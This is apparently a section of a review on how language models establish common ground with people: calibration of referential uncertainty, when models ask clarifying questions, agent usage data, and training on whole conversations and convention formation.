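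These models may have done better together than the two copies of GPT-5.2 because they received feedback after every choice, as Hawkins and colleagues' simulated speakers did. But the mixed pairs received the same feedback. Jones and colleagues conclude that the ability to form conventions belongs to a pair, not an individual. Ana and Ben's codes in the tapping game also belong to them as a pair.

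### Does a model know when it is unsure?

An assistant needs reliable probabilities to judge when a question is worth asking. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, September 2026) tested whether language models have such probabilities. It reused the puzzles in which a person had directed GPT-4.1 without seeing its work. For each instruction, the model estimated how likely each piece was to be the one the person meant.

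GPT-4.1 placed the right piece 53% of the time, and the probability it reported for its choice averaged 55%, so its overall confidence was about right. But the reported probabilities did not separate right choices from mistakes very well. A randomly selected right choice had a higher probability than a randomly selected wrong one about 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The probabilities that the model assigned to the piece numbers as it wrote its commands averaged 97%, which was much too high.

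The researchers also replayed the instructions with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and varied the difficulty. All three models reported more uncertainty when an instruction was vague. But when the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% and the reported uncertainty hardly changed. The models often moved most of their confidence to a wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones. A model that asks only when it is unsure would therefore miss many of these mistakes.

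The models also seldom asked for clarification when they did report uncertainty. With pictures of the board, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. GPT-5.5 had somewhat less need to ask than GPT-5, since it got 67% of its placements right compared with GPT-5's 58%, but it still got a third of them wrong.

Asking questions is valuable at that error rate. In the two-shape task, the assistant's best guess was also right two times in three, and it gained about 0.47 points by asking. A builder that could tell which instructions were doubtful would get most of this benefit with far fewer questions.

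### What a partner can tell from the reply

A director who can't see the board has to judge the builder's understanding from its messages, but GPT-4.1, as the builder, often just repeated the director's words. To find out what would help, the researchers showed recorded exchanges to 210 people, who took the director's role and decided whether to accept each placement or intervene. In these recordings, the model had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time.

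| What people saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus an exact description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, plus a warning of doubt on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| The description, plus a warning whenever the model had reported high uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board itself | 65% | 30% |

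People couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones with the original message. A builder can repeat "the pink piece" while holding the wrong pink piece. If the builder describes the piece it chose, the director can compare that description with the target.

The warnings in the third row worked about as well as seeing the board, but the researchers could place them accurately only because they knew the right answers. An assistant would have to rely on its own uncertainty, as in the fourth row. Of the 42 placements flagged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong. If the warnings had been assigned at random, about 64% would have fallen on wrong placements. People became more suspicious of right placements as well as wrong ones, and judged no better than they had with the description alone.

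These people judged recordings and couldn't continue the conversation. In a live exchange, an unnecessary warning might require only a quick "yes, that one" in reply, so the study may overstate the harm of poorly targeted warnings.

### Agents in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how often a model asks for clarification in ordinary work, which puzzles don't establish. It covers about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

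Not all of its stops were for grounding in the narrow sense:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
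| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

A user who interrupts to supply missing context has both noticed the problem and started the repair. Some of these interruptions were probably unavoidable, because the agent had no sign that anything was missing. In other cases, a question from the agent would have saved the user from having to watch for the problem.

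Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, but they also more often let it run without approving each step. They seem to have moved from checking every action to watching for problems.

Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, which may be one reason it behaves differently from the early chatbots. But the data don't show whether the agent asked at the right moments, because a count of the questions it asked leaves out the ones it should have asked. Claude also did the classifying, and Anthropic notes that some questions may have been unnecessary and that features such as a planning mode could affect the numbers.

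### Words of grounding and a record of what is shared

Counting questions and acknowledgements measures only the words used to establish common ground. Ana also needs Ben to keep an accurate record of what they have settled, so that she doesn't have to explain the door again on the other side of the house.

Language models can produce the wording of grounding and repair without keeping track of what the partners have established. In some games between two copies of GPT-5.2, the builder asked for confirmation, the director answered, the two went through a repair, and the builder still chose the wrong basket. Conversely, GPT-4.1's probabilities contained some information about which pieces were doubtful, but its messages gave the director almost none of it.

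GPT-5.2 received the full message history in every game, so lack of access to the conversation doesn't explain this. But a transcript doesn't list which descriptions the partners accepted, which they later corrected, or which corrections still apply, so the model has to work these out again each time it replies.

In an assistance game, the assistant's belief about the goal serves as the record. The assistant can't acknowledge a correction and then ignore it, unless it thinks the correction was uninformative. But the record leaves out names like "the long C", because it covers only the goal.

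People who build systems on language models try to make the record visible. Practitioners interviewed by Vishwarupe and colleagues had models restate their assumptions, summarise the state of the task or point out what they were unsure of. They also narrowed tasks and split them into stages, which leaves less to keep track of. A restatement helps most when the person can check it against something the model has done, as when the model describes a piece it has already placed.

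Changing partners would test a model's record of common ground better than counting shared words does. The tangram directors mostly dropped their short names when they got a new partner. A model that had only learned to write shorter messages in later rounds would still call a basket the "scary rodent" with a new partner. None of these experiments with language models changed partners.

### Training on whole conversations

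If raters who judge single replies discourage questions, one remedy is to judge the whole conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give a simulated user a goal g and have it continue the conversation from each reply that the model might send. They then score the finished conversations against the goal:

reward for a reply = average score of the whole conversation, given g, over the simulated continuations

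The model learns to prefer replies with higher rewards. Suppose it can answer an ambiguous request immediately and be right half the time, or ask a clarifying question first and be right nine times in ten. If a right answer earns 1 point and an extra exchange subtracts 0.1, asking first averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points and answering immediately averages 0.5.

The comparison changes if the user can correct a wrong answer. If a correction also reduces the reward by 0.1 and leads to a good result nine times in ten, the expected reward for answering first is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, which is more than for asking. So this kind of reward teaches a model to ask only when a question raises the expected reward, provided that the simulated user reacts as real people do.

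This is close to the assistance game that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed for chatbots, except that the model learns which replies tend to go well without calculating a belief. Poelitz and colleagues cite the work as evidence that models collaborate better with people when they learn more of the behaviour that builds common ground. The work depends on a simulated user, which is a weakness because Suh and colleagues found that similar assistants' gains with a role-playing user didn't carry over to people.

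Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained open-weight Gemma and Llama models to shorten their descriptions as people do with a conversation partner. After training on text-only naming tasks, the models' messages became up to 26% shorter when they referred to the same things again. The trained models also did better than the originals on a task of answering questions about documents over several turns.

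*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) trained a model through games between models, with no new human data. The reward favored success and penalized long messages. When the trained model then described photographs and tangrams to people, its messages became up to 41% shorter over the game, while success rose by 15%. People also responded faster. Training with only the success reward or only the length penalty didn't produce conventions.

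That result may explain why prompts for brevity failed in Jones and colleagues' mixed pairs. Such prompts address only the length of the messages, but the model also has to learn which words this partner will still understand.

In Vaduguru and colleagues' game, the model and the person share a reward, as in an assistance game, but their roles are reversed. The model knows the target and the person has to infer it, so the training produces a better director. An assistant that builds Ana's house has to learn the names she uses, and the training doesn't directly reward that.

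### An agent that slows a group down

Partners sometimes agree too soon. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained agents to join a group's discussion and question its assumptions without giving the answer. In one task, a group sees four cards, such as D, A, 4 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, but many people want to turn over the 4. In the other task, a group works out the weights of five blocks with a balance scale.

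The agent's difficulty is that a group may not take its remark as intended. If it suggests turning over an odd number, the others may add the 7 to their list and keep the 4. In symbols, the probability that the remark has effect a in situation s is

P(a | s) = the sum over all remarks a′ of π(a′ | s) · C(a | s, a′)

where π is the agent's policy and C is the probability that the group turns remark a′ into a. Nath and colleagues prove that common preference-training methods produce policies that are optimal only if nobody changes the remarks in this way.

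An assistance game can represent the same problem by including a model of how the human responds, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do for instructions. Its solution is then only as good as that model. Nath and colleagues instead use a training method that accounts for where the group's beliefs conflict.

They trained the agents from Llama 3, a small open model from 2024, and tested them in groups where all the other members were also language models. Groups using their method solved the card task 48.5% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the next best method. In the block task, groups with their agent agreed on slightly fewer claims than groups with the runner-up (5.1 against 5.7), but a smaller share of those claims was wrong (7% against 17%).

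An earlier, longer version of Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) describes a second condition, in which the simulated group members were told to acknowledge the agent's remarks but not act on them. Success on the card task then rose to 52.6%, and the number of claims agreed in the block task rose from 5.1 to 8.3. The researchers take this as a sign that their agent can cope with resistance. But if groups do better when told not to act on the agent's remarks, those remarks may not be what helps them. The main results compare the agents only with each other, so a trial with people would also need groups that work without an agent.
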